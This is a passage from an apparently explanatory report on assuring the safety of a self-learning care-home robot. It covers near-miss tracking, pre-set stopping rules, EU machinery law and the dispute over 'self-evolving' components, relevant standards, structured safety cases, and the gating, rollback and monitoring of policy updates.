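A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not. In the day room, the robot might stop with less than 5 cm to spare, or a carer might put a walking frame back just in time. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they can reveal a problem in time to correct it. But researchers have little incentive to share them. Liang and colleagues point out that academic publishing does not encourage papers about failures, and that research groups repeat one another's mistakes as a result.

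The safety filter can log its own stops but not the hazards it fails to detect, though people's reactions may reveal some of those. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports how people reacted to a robot's errors during a three-week public trial. Such reactions are a reliable sign of errors in the laboratory, but in public, other people, phones and the surroundings also trigger them. A gasp in the day room may be about the television, so it is a reason to check the recording but not enough to count as a near miss. The stops need checking too. Liang and colleagues note that a robot's abrupt halt can startle passers-by into dodging it, and a resident who dodges may fall.

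Comparing two independent records gives a rough estimate of how many near misses are missing from both. Suppose carers report 12 in a week, a reviewer who watches all the video finds 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The carers caught 8 of the reviewer's 20, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all near misses, there were 12 / 0.4 = 30. The two lists contain 24 different events, so neither the carers nor the reviewer recorded about six. The true total is probably higher, since events hard to notice in the room also tend to be hard to see on video.

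A fall in the number of reports is good news only if people are still reporting the problems they see. Carers will report less if they have to fill in a long form or expect blame. A button on the wall that saves the last two minutes of video would take a second to press, and someone else could write the description later.

### Stopping rules fixed beforehand

Rules for stopping a trial are harder to argue with if they are written before it begins. After an incident, the people involved can usually find a reason to continue, such as unusual circumstances or a bug that the engineers have already found. Some events should stop the trial at once, such as any injury, a failure of the filter to detect a person, or a stop button that does not work. Someone independent of the developer should decide whether the trial restarts.

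Near misses need a number, because a few will occur even if nothing has changed. Suppose the expert group has accepted an average of three a week. If they occur independently, the chance of *k* or more in a week is

1 − Σ e⁻³3ⁱ / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

The probability of seven or more in a week is 3.4%. A rule that pauses the trial at seven would therefore rarely cause a false alarm in any one week, though the chance of at least one over 12 weeks is about 34%. If the true rate tripled to nine a week, the rule would have a 79% chance of pausing the trial in the first week at that rate. A threshold of eight reduces the chance of a false alarm over 12 weeks to about 13%, but also reduces the chance of catching the tripled rate in the first week to 68%. Seven is the better choice because, with frail residents in the room, a needless pause does much less harm than a missed warning.

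The length of each trial also needs to be set in advance, so that the developer can't end it early after a good start. A robot that causes a serious near miss once every four weeks, on average, has a 78% chance of getting through the first week without one and a 37% chance of getting through four weeks. Over the three months planned for the day room, that chance falls to about 4%.

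## Finding the laws and standards that apply

Even if the care-home robot passes all six trials, its manufacturer must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) to sell it in the European Union from 20 January 2027. This regulation, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer assesses the risks, shows that the design meets the regulation's safety requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. It can do all this itself for most machines, but for some it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

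Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the regulation never uses the word "robot". It covers machinery, meaning linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined together "for a specific application". Exploring is an odd fit for "a specific application", but the care-home robot also does small jobs on request, which is probably specific enough.

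The regulation does not cover machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The early trials could therefore fall outside it, though a day room with residents in it would be hard to call a laboratory. The regulation also excludes some household appliances, so a version of the robot sold for private homes might come under other product-safety laws.

### Which parts need an outside assessor

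A notified body must always assess a component that uses machine learning to perform a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the body must still assess that system, but not the rest of the machine. The regulation treats a function as a safety function if it carries out a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk.

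Whether a robot falls into this category depends on the part that protects people. The care-home robot's exploration policy decides whether to investigate a cushion or a cup, which is not a safety function. If a fixed filter with a laser scanner provides all the protection, the robot appears to fall outside the category, even if its policy changes every night. The robot falls inside the category if the filter itself learns, for example by shortening its stopping distance after months without a collision.

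The policy also falls into the category if the designers' risk assessment counts the robot's learned gentleness as a protective measure, because the policy is then performing a safety function. A learned balancing policy is in a similar position if a humanoid needs it to stop without falling over.

A fixed filter may also need outside assessment. A second list in the regulation includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions. A company that sells these as separate components can assess them itself if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised) covering every relevant requirement. Otherwise, a notified body must assess them.

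These rules give manufacturers a reason to choose a simple filter, which is also easier to test. But they may discourage some useful technology. For example, a camera with a trained neural network can detect a resident's outstretched hand that a laser scanner mounted low would miss, but the camera may be harder to certify.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

Whether the camera needs a notified body depends on the term "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. The term can be read narrowly, to cover only components that keep learning after deployment, or broadly, to cover any component that learned its behaviour, even if it no longer learns.

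Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading and explicitly includes reinforcement learning systems frozen before use. It argues that the regulation addresses the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which remains after training ends. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business if this reading prevailed, and it cites no court ruling or official guidance. The regulation's preamble does give this reading some support. Mahler explains that the preamble justifies the stricter rules by referring to dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen neural network can have.

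The wording fits the narrow reading better. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and uses the two together to identify products that need certification. If everything that uses machine learning were self-evolving, the second property would be redundant. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour during the machine's life, and that phrase fits poorly with a network that no longer changes.

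The two readings give different answers for some common designs:

| What protects people | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter with a laser scanner; the exploring policy may be frozen or still learning | Outside the category | Outside |
| Filter that detects people with a frozen neural network | Outside | Inside |
| Humanoid's frozen balancing policy, needed for a safe stop | Outside | Inside |
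| Filter that adjusts itself after deployment | Inside | Inside |

Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the guide will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the drafting group had not fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, and the chapter on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

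A manufacturer that adopts the narrow reading and turns out to be wrong will have sold robots without the required outside assessment. For a component that protects a frail person from a moving arm, it would be wise to get that assessment under either reading.

### What a self-evolving robot must be able to do

The law still applies to the exploring policy if it stays out of the notified-body category. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the safety requirements, has three rules for the control systems of self-evolving machines designed to operate with some autonomy. These rules apply whether or not the learning part performs a safety function, so they cover the care-home robot if its policy keeps learning. On the broad reading, they also cover a frozen policy.

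The most awkward rule for a curious robot is that its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Designers can define the movement space easily enough by confining the base to the day room and fitting mechanical stops to the arm. The task is harder to define because the robot explores to find things to do that nobody has specified.

If the manufacturer defines the task as "explore the day room", almost any action complies, so the rule protects nobody. If it lists every permitted skill, the robot can no longer discover new ones. Defining permitted kinds of activity is probably the workable option, like the groups of goals that staff could approve in advance. The robot could then invent a new way to stack cups but could not open a handbag. Mahler raises the further difficulty that users often decide a robot's tasks and working area, and may change them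 from day to day. Mahler expects technical standards to resolve such questions.

A component other than the learner has to enforce the definition, and it will probably use a trained network to tell a cushion from a handbag. If the manufacturer relies on that network to prevent injuries, for example by keeping the robot away from hot drinks, the network may be performing a safety function. On the broad reading, it would then need assessment by a notified body, even though the fixed filter did not.

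So a robot that sets its own goals can probably comply if it chooses them within a definition that somebody else wrote and a separate component enforces, but a fully open-ended robot, which may do whatever its reward leads it to, probably cannot. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close as it can. That would be a weak defence for an open-ended robot, because the manufacturer could have given it a smaller task.

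The second rule requires that the robot be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and that the data be kept for one year. If the filter stops the arm twice an hour for 10 hours a day, that is 7,300 stops a year. A log of stops leaves out the people the filter fails to detect, so the filter should also record what it detected when it let the arm move. The rule does not require a record of why the policy directed the robot toward someone, though investigators would want one.

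The records exist only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and nothing tells the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A resident's family could face the same problem, although Mahler notes that other laws may require disclosure after an accident.

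The third rule is that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays inherently safe. A stop button alone may not satisfy this. If the robot has learned to pull at blankets, stopping it ends one attempt but leaves the habit in place. Correcting it would mean restoring an earlier copy of the policy or blocking the behaviour, and "at all times" suggests that staff should be able to do this even at night and on weekends.

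Annex III also prohibits any change to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. This is a strong legal argument for putting the filter's settings where the learner cannot change them. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the robot's intended learning. A manufacturer may have a defence if the robot learns a truly surprising skill, but not if it learns to open drawers, which is a predictable result of a novelty reward.

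### Supervision, explanation and stress

The care-home robot would also count as autonomous mobile machinery, since it moves around and protects people without an operator's constant involvement. Such machines need, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets someone monitor them remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the machine must alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation arises. The machine must not run while the function is inactive.

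The supervisor may use this function only to start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function does not cover steering the arm to free it from a drawer, so the manufacturer would have to design that remote control to meet separate requirements. The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when following a remote order.

Several other requirements fit the evidence on human oversight. An emergency stop must be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Designers should also avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which weakens any safety case that depends on one carer watching five robots all afternoon.

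Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. Like approving goals, explaining actions is harder when the robot has a novelty reward, since a reason such as "because this view is rare" would not help a carer much. The regulation's definition of an operator covers people who run, move, clean or maintain the machine, so it would normally include carers but not residents. For residents, the regulation requires only an "adequate and appropriate" response, for instance through speech or movement.

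The requirements also cover psychological stress caused by interacting with a machine. A robot that keeps startling the same resident could therefore breach them without touching her.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation. An AI system in a machine would have counted as high-risk if it was a safety component and the machinery rules required a third-party assessment. It would then have had to meet the AI Act's own requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively.

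The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

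For about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, a manufacturer therefore has to provide the supervisory function, the stop controls and the means of correction described above, but not the fuller human oversight required by the AI Act. It may follow standards written for the AI Act, and doing so will count as evidence of compliance. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

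EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is less critical, saying that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than remove them, though the outcome will depend on what the delegated acts contain. During negotiations over the law, the German machine builders' association VDMA warned that a halfway solution might create more confusion than benefit. It preferred to keep the original provisions if legislators could not agree on a real simplification.

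Two gaps may remain after August 2028. The delegated acts have to cover only AI systems that count as high-risk, and the old test for that still applies. A policy that keeps learning behind a fixed filter is not a safety component, so the new oversight rules may never apply to it. The dispute over "self-evolving" affects both who assesses a learned filter and whether the oversight rules cover it.

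The other gap concerns the care home. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the delegated acts are not required to reflect that article. The manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot that people can supervise, while no equivalent rule for machinery requires the home to put a trained person in charge of it. General duties to protect workers and residents still apply. Even without a specific rule, a safety case that relies on a supervisor should state that person's role and training.

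The AI Act can still apply directly to other software in the robot. For example, software that analyses residents' faces for signs of distress may count as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as high-risk in its own right. The requirements for such software start on 2 December 2027. It could then face stricter oversight rules than the software that moves the robot's arm towards a resident.

### Standards that assume somebody knows the task

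Standards could resolve many questions the regulation leaves open, but most predate it. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards in April 2026. The Commission planned to recognise them again, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A manufacturer can use such a restricted standard to support claims about brakes or guards, but not about what the robot may learn.

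Three international standards come closest to covering the care-home robot, but none fits it well. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part on industrial robots and another on their applications and work cells. It excludes healthcare and relies on an integrator who knows what the robot will do in a particular cell. Its methods for calculating separation distances and contact limits are still useful in a day room, but following the standard would not show that the robot is safe there.

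ISO 13482 is the better match. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and handle objects, and a revision that was in draft in early 2025 would widen it to service robots generally. It also addresses hazards from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions. But it starts from the robot's intended use, and a wrong decision is easiest to identify when there is a task to compare it with. The standard therefore gives an assessor much less basis for judging whether a robot with no task was wrong to pick up a walking stick.

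ISO 25785-1, which was at an early drafting stage in 2025, is meant for industrial robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. It should help with stopping such a robot safely, but its industrial scope would exclude a humanoid in a care home, and it covers how a robot stays upright rather than how it chooses what to do.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or social and ethical questions. Exploring robots lack a standard way to define their permitted range of activity and to test that they stay within it.

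### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, so a company can usually sell a robot of this kind without federal approval unless it is a medical device. Employers must protect their workers from recognised serious hazards, and nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid must keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible. The national standard for industrial robots, which adopts ISO 10218, is voluntary. Much of the decision about whether a robot is safe enough to use therefore falls to the care home, its insurers and, after an accident, the courts. They might not see the manufacturer's test results before the robot arrives.

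China is relying more on new standards. A draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028. That could produce detailed rules sooner than the EU's general requirements do, but the number of standards is little indication of whether any will address robots that choose their own goals. The care-home robot, which has wheels and a single arm, may not count as a humanoid.

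## Writing the safety case, deciding, and controlling later changes

The developers of the care-home robot now have a hazard list, test results, trial records and legal documents. Somebody has to decide whether these justify letting the robot into the day room, and a safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm stops within 0.4 s of a stop signal". The evidence might be 500 timed stops. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this case, the tests included the heaviest load and the slowest posture, so other stops should be quicker.

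A good case also states the doubts that could defeat the argument. One doubt here is that brakes wear. The developers can address it by timing a stop every morning and keeping the robot parked if the stop takes too long. A smaller doubt remains because a brake could still fail later in the day, and the case should record who accepted that risk.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in which the top claim branches into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adds a black square wherever a reader needs separate reasons for confidence, for example that the hazard list is complete. For an exploring robot, much of the dispute will be about that completeness, because a case can show that designers have dealt with every hazard on the list without giving any reason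 to think that none are missing.

### What the existing methods assume

In SACE, a method from the University of York, the top claim of the safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Separate arguments support it for operation inside and outside the defined operating context. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Its first activity is to define what the system does autonomously. For example, an office robot might deliver small packages but leave the loading to people. Later stages analyse the system's decisions in each scenario. This approach assumes a fixed function, which the care-home robot has only while it is doing jobs on request. SACE also covers only the work done before deployment, so it is little help with a policy that changes afterwards.

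York's companion method for learned components is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It concentrates on networks that learn from a fixed set of examples before use. AMLAS would suit a frozen network that detects people, but it assumes that the model stays fixed. If developers test in a simulator, it also requires evidence that the simulator represents the real operating environment.

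*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and had a collision rate of 7.6%, so it passed. A separate team then ran tests whose plan the developers had not seen, including 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. In those 250 trials, success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed.

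The example also shows that evidence can easily fall short of a claim. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the test result is an average of 15.9 steps, so many missions could have taken more than 20. The success rate exceeded its target by two missions in 1,000, but chance alone could change the result by about 30 in either direction. The method assumes a fixed task and a policy that doesn't change during verification, and Imrie and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) also found that safety cases for such components are hard to construct. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, they tried a different framework on three small-drone applications.

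UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, is used to judge safety cases and doesn't prescribe a process for writing them. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. UL describes the standard's purpose as checking that a case is reasonably complete and well formed. In principle, a developer could therefore satisfy it with a well-argued case for a robot whose risks no care home would accept.

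UL 4600 allows for a model that changes. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard mandates safety performance indicators, measurements used to keep checking the safety case against data from real use. But the standard also requires a hazard log, and someone still has to think of the hazards to list for a curious robot.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem with its "continuous-evolution pattern", in which developers run the old and new versions of a system through comparable tests and argue that the new one is at least as safe. This works if the two versions do similar things. But if an update taught the robot to open lids, the old version has no record of lid-opening for comparison.

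### Five claims for the care-home robot

The top claim might read, "The robot is acceptably safe in this day room for 10 hours a day, among its residents, visitors and trained staff, when handling cushions and cups with lids." Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the designers have found the serious harms that the robot's reach, speed, force and objects allow | Hazard table; copies trained in different simulated rooms; a record of surprises during trials | A harm nobody has imagined |
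| Contact: no command from the policy can make the robot injure someone by touch | Measured stops and contact forces; filter tests; component data | People the sensors miss; limits for frail skin |
| Behaviour: what the robot does within those limits is acceptable | A list of permitted activities that a separate component enforces; trials with people | Harms that depend on meaning |
| Oversight: staff can stop, free and correct the robot, and will notice slow harms | Timed drills on ordinary shifts; staffing records | Busy afternoons |
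| Change: the other four claims stay true after every change | Saved versions; tests before updates; practised rollback; monitoring | Changes that nobody records |

The behaviour claim is the weakest. The filter tests can't support it, because the filter has no information about whose tea is whose. Trials can support it, but they are short. Ninety days at 10 hours a day is 900 hours, so even if nobody chokes on a swapped drink in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one such event in 300 hours, or one a month. For the gravest harms, the developers therefore have to argue that the robot has no opportunity to cause them, for instance because staff keep thickened drinks out of its reach. That argument depends on staff remembering to do so, and the developers should record this doubt too.

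Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the other four claims and 70% sure of this one. If the doubts are independent, she should be only 57% sure of the top claim (0.95⁴ × 0.7). Raising her confidence in the contact claim to 99% would bring the total to 59%, while raising her confidence in the behaviour claim to 85% would bring it to 69%. The percentages are only judgements, but they suggest that the next month of work should focus on the behaviour claim. Developers may be tempted to work on the filter instead, because progress there is easier to measure.

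### Deciding from simulation alone

Suppose the first file contains a million simulated hours without an injury, ten million commands that the filter's code handled correctly, and a list of hazards found by training ten copies of the robot in different simulated rooms.

The contact claim is only partly supported. The filter's logic works if the measured distance is correct and the arm brakes as expected, but the file contains no evidence for either condition. Nobody has timed the real brakes, measured a real impact or put a blanket over a real dummy. The listed hazards belong on the list, but the file can't show that the list is complete.

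The behaviour claim has almost no support, because developers wrote the simulated residents' reactions and the million hours mainly test their own assumptions. The oversight claim has none, since no carer has ever pressed the button. The change claim has a little support if the software has saved and restored policies in the simulator. An assessor should refuse to let this robot near residents, even if she doesn't believe it is dangerous, because four of the five claims lack real-world evidence and the fifth, about contact, is supported only by its logic.

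The same file can justify a trial of the real robot behind a fence, because that trial needs a different top claim: "Nobody can be within the robot's reach while it has power." The argument for this claim depends on the fence, a gate switch and a relay, not on what the policy does. Similar parts on Lundteigen's circular saw had about 2.2 dangerous failures per million hours at 960 openings a day. If staff open the gate 20 times a day, the same calculation gives about 0.05 per million hours.

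The fence also has to stop flying objects. With the base parked, a cup that leaves the gripper at 1.0 m/s from a height of 1.2 m lands about half a metre away, so a solid panel would be enough. Simulation can show which learned skills throw things or strain the arm, so the testers can leave those until last.

### Deciding again with evidence from hardware

Now suppose the developers have measured the stops and contact forces, finished the filter tests, and completed every trial up to and including three months in the supervised day room. All the results are within the limits set beforehand. The contact and oversight claims have direct evidence, and the behaviour claim has some. Whether that is enough depends on how the robot will learn after approval.

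If the policy is frozen, the assessor can reasonably approve the robot for this day room, because the evidence describes the same policy that residents will encounter. The approval should name that version, keep the restrictions on drinks and walking frames, and expire after a fixed period unless somebody renews it.

If a robot keeps learning behind a fixed filter, most of the support for the contact claim still holds, provided the filter faces the same kinds of demand as it did on the rigs. But the support for the behaviour claim starts to go out of date with the first update. If the policy changes while residents are in the room, nobody can test the new behaviour before they meet it, so an assessor should refuse that arrangement. She could approve a slower one, in which the robot collects experience by day with a frozen policy, trains overnight, and uses the new policy only after it passes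 a set of tests. This would be sensible only after the robot has a good record with a frozen policy and its developers have shown that they can restore an old version.

A robot that keeps learning without fixed bounds still should not be approved to work near people, though it can continue learning behind the fence. The rig tests don't support its safety case because it has no filter for them to test, and its three good months were under policies it no longer uses.

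### Testing updates before they go live

A safety claim applies to a particular policy, robot body and set of conditions, as *Physical AI* points out. The developers therefore need a record of which tests they ran on which version of each part. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends a rule that marks a test result as stale when something it depends on changes. For example, fitting a heavier gripper makes the measured stopping times and contact forces stale but leaves the tests of the filter's logic valid. A software rollback would not undo that change, because someone would have to refit the old gripper.

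Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, evaluated a pre-release test on a simulated two-armed robot that fits a peg into a hole. A new version replaced the old one only if its average reward over 30 episodes was no more than 10% lower. The researchers damaged 12 new versions by adding noise to their parameters, and the test rejected all 12, though they acknowledge that they made the damage large enough for this to be nearly certain. Without the test, the damaged versions lowered the robot's reward by 14.5% on average. The test also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, but nobody knows how many of those were really worse.

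This gate measures reward, so it would need changes to suit a curious robot. If the care-home robot became more interested in residents' sleeves, its intrinsic reward might rise and the new version would pass. Its gate should instead count contacts, spills, blocked routes and filter interventions in a fixed set of scenes, with the new policy and the filter running together. Thirty episodes are also too few, because by the rule of three, 30 runs without harm rule out only harm rates above about 10%.

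Each new version should be compared with the version the assessor approved. If it is compared only with the previous one, the robot's behaviour could drift a long way through small changes. For example, if every nightly update is allowed to cause 5% more near misses than the one before, 30 updates could more than quadruple them (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3).

Developers can also limit how much the choice of actions changes. One measure compares how often the new and approved policies choose each kind of action *a* in the same recorded situations:

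D = ½ Σ |π_new(a) − π_approved(a)|.

If the robot used to pick the left and right cushions equally often and now picks the left one 70% of the time, D is 0.20. If it used to reach towards laps 1% of the time and now does so 8% of the time, D is only 0.07. A single limit of 0.1 would block the harmless change and allow the dangerous one. The plan needs a separate limit for each kind of action, with very tight limits for actions near people.

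Updating less often is an easy safeguard too. Suppose 2% of new versions are dangerous and the gate misses one in 20 of those. A dangerous version would then get through about once every three years with nightly updates, and about once every 19 years with weekly updates. The real benefit would be smaller, because a version is more likely to become dangerous over a week of learning than over a night.

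### Rolling back, and reopening approval

Qin and colleagues also tested automatic rollback, which restored the previous version when performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions. All three misses came in one run, where the measured drops were between 6% and 13.4%, too small to trigger it. Rollback also acts only after the new version is in use, which in a day room means after residents have met it, so it can back up the gate but not replace it.

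Rolling back a curious robot poses an extra problem because its reward depends on its memory of what it has already seen. If the developers restore last week's memory along with last week's policy, everything the robot has discovered since then becomes novel again. With the same reward in the same room, it will probably learn to pull at blankets a second time. If they keep the newer memory, they will be running a combination of policy and memory that nobody has tested. Either way, they also need to change something else, such as the list of permitted activities.

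When many robots share a policy, one bad update can cause the same failure at every site. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises this danger about shared models. A manufacturer with 500 robots could release each update first to five of them, in homes that have agreed to this. *Towards Safe World Models* also recommends treating the authority to approve and roll back versions as part of the safety case. A night carer who sees the robot frighten someone should know whether she may restore the old policy herself.

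*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a change affects the robot's body, its physical authority, people's exposure to hazards or its core behaviour. For the care-home robot, that could mean:

| Change | What the developers repeat | Does it reopen approval? |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight update within the permitted activities | The gate tests | No |
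| A new type of cup within the approved weight | Grip, spill and stopping tests | No |
| A new gripper, sensor or brake | Stops, contacts and the affected filter tests | Yes, for the contact claim |
| Any change to the filter's code or settings | The filter tests, from zero | Yes |
| A new kind of activity, such as opening lids | Hazard analysis; trials with staff and volunteers | Yes |
| A different room, or much frailer residents | Hazard analysis; the supervised trial | Yes |
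| An injury, or a hazard missing from the list | Whatever the investigation shows to be unsound | Yes, and the robot stops meanwhile |

Care homes could easily overlook a change of residents because it involves no new hardware or software. But a blow from the robot that would not have injured the previous residents may injure the new ones.

### Comparison with medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving some changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer's plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The law firm Ballard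 Spahr (2025) notes that the plan should include criteria for rolling changes back and assess the changes both individually and together, which should help to catch gradual drift.

A plan may cover changes that software makes automatically, according to the National Law Review, and changes that differ from site to site, according to Healthcare Dive. In principle, this allows a device to keep learning. But Healthcare Dive also reports that the FDA wants every planned change to be specific and verifiable by the manufacturer. "Handle new cups weighing up to 0.4 kg" would qualify because the manufacturer can write the test before the robot has learned anything, but nobody can set a pass mark for an unknown skill, so "Learn whatever is novel" would not qualify.

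In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA says that a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and that failing the plan's own performance criteria can count as a deviation from it. A deviation would generally make it illegal to sell the device. The care-home robot is unlikely to be a medical device, but its approval could work the same way. The robot could get better at approved activities without another review, but a new kind of activity would go back to the assessor.

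### Warning signs after deployment

A measurement is most useful when it is tied to a specific claim, because staff then know which part of the safety case to doubt if the value is unexpected. For most of the signs below, either an unexpectedly high or an unexpectedly low value can indicate a problem.

| Sign | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Filter interventions per hour near people | The policy is taking more risks, or has found something interesting beside residents | A more careful policy, or people the filter no longer detects |
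| Stopping time in the morning test | Worn brakes | A fault in the timing |
| Undetected people in a sample of video | A dirty sensor, new blankets or moved furniture | Better detection, or tired reviewers |
| Behaviours per week that staff had not expected | New skills; a hazard list going out of date | A settled robot, or staff who have stopped writing things down |
| Stops by staff | Slow harms that the filter misses | Fewer problems, or staff who have given up on the button |
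| Residents in the day room while the robot runs | Growing acceptance, or a robot that attracts a crowd | Residents staying away because they dislike it |

Qin and colleagues ran into a problem with the first of these. They built a filter for simulated robot arms and judged it by how many safety violations it prevented. On five of six tasks it prevented at least 98%, but mostly by cancelling the robot's movements altogether, because a forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace. The robots completed no tasks. On the sixth task the filter prevented only 35%, partly because it monitored only one arm of a two-armed robot. Staff at the care home should therefore read the filter's count alongside the number of jobs the robot finishes.

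A rise in interventions can also undermine the contact claim even if the filter has not changed, because the filter tests were based on two demands an hour. At 20 an hour, the same results support a claim no stronger than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

### Independent review, and whether safety cases are honest

Somebody other than the developer should judge the safety case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that an independent assessor under UL 4600 may be an employee of the company. An employee may know the robot better than an outsider, but may also feel pressure to approve it in time for launch. For robots used around frail residents, a better assessor would have no stake in the sale, access to the raw data and the power to refuse approval.

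A second reader also catches ordinary mistakes. In the paper by Imrie and colleagues, the formulas for checking the delivery vehicle swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they would require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of its missions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the reported results make sense only if the codes are switched back.

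Critics have a deeper objection, that people write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. A developer who has spent five years on a care-home robot and has a customer waiting faces much the same temptation. The format may make this worse, because it requires an argument that the robot is safe, and an able engineer can usually produce one.

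Defenders of safety cases usually reply that the fault lies in how people use them. A written argument at least shows an outsider what to challenge, whereas a certificate or a folder of test results does not. The process can also lead to a refusal, as it did for Imrie and colleagues' simulated vehicle. This reply is fair, but it depends on precautions that the format does not provide. The developers would have to write the claims and pass marks before the tests, record every later change to them, and pay someone to argue that the robot is unsafe.

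The reply also fails if nobody involved can say no. Before reading the care-home file, an assessor could ask the developer which trial result would have made the company withdraw the robot, and where it wrote that down before the trials began. If there is no such result, the trials had no bearing on the decision, however well the file is argued.
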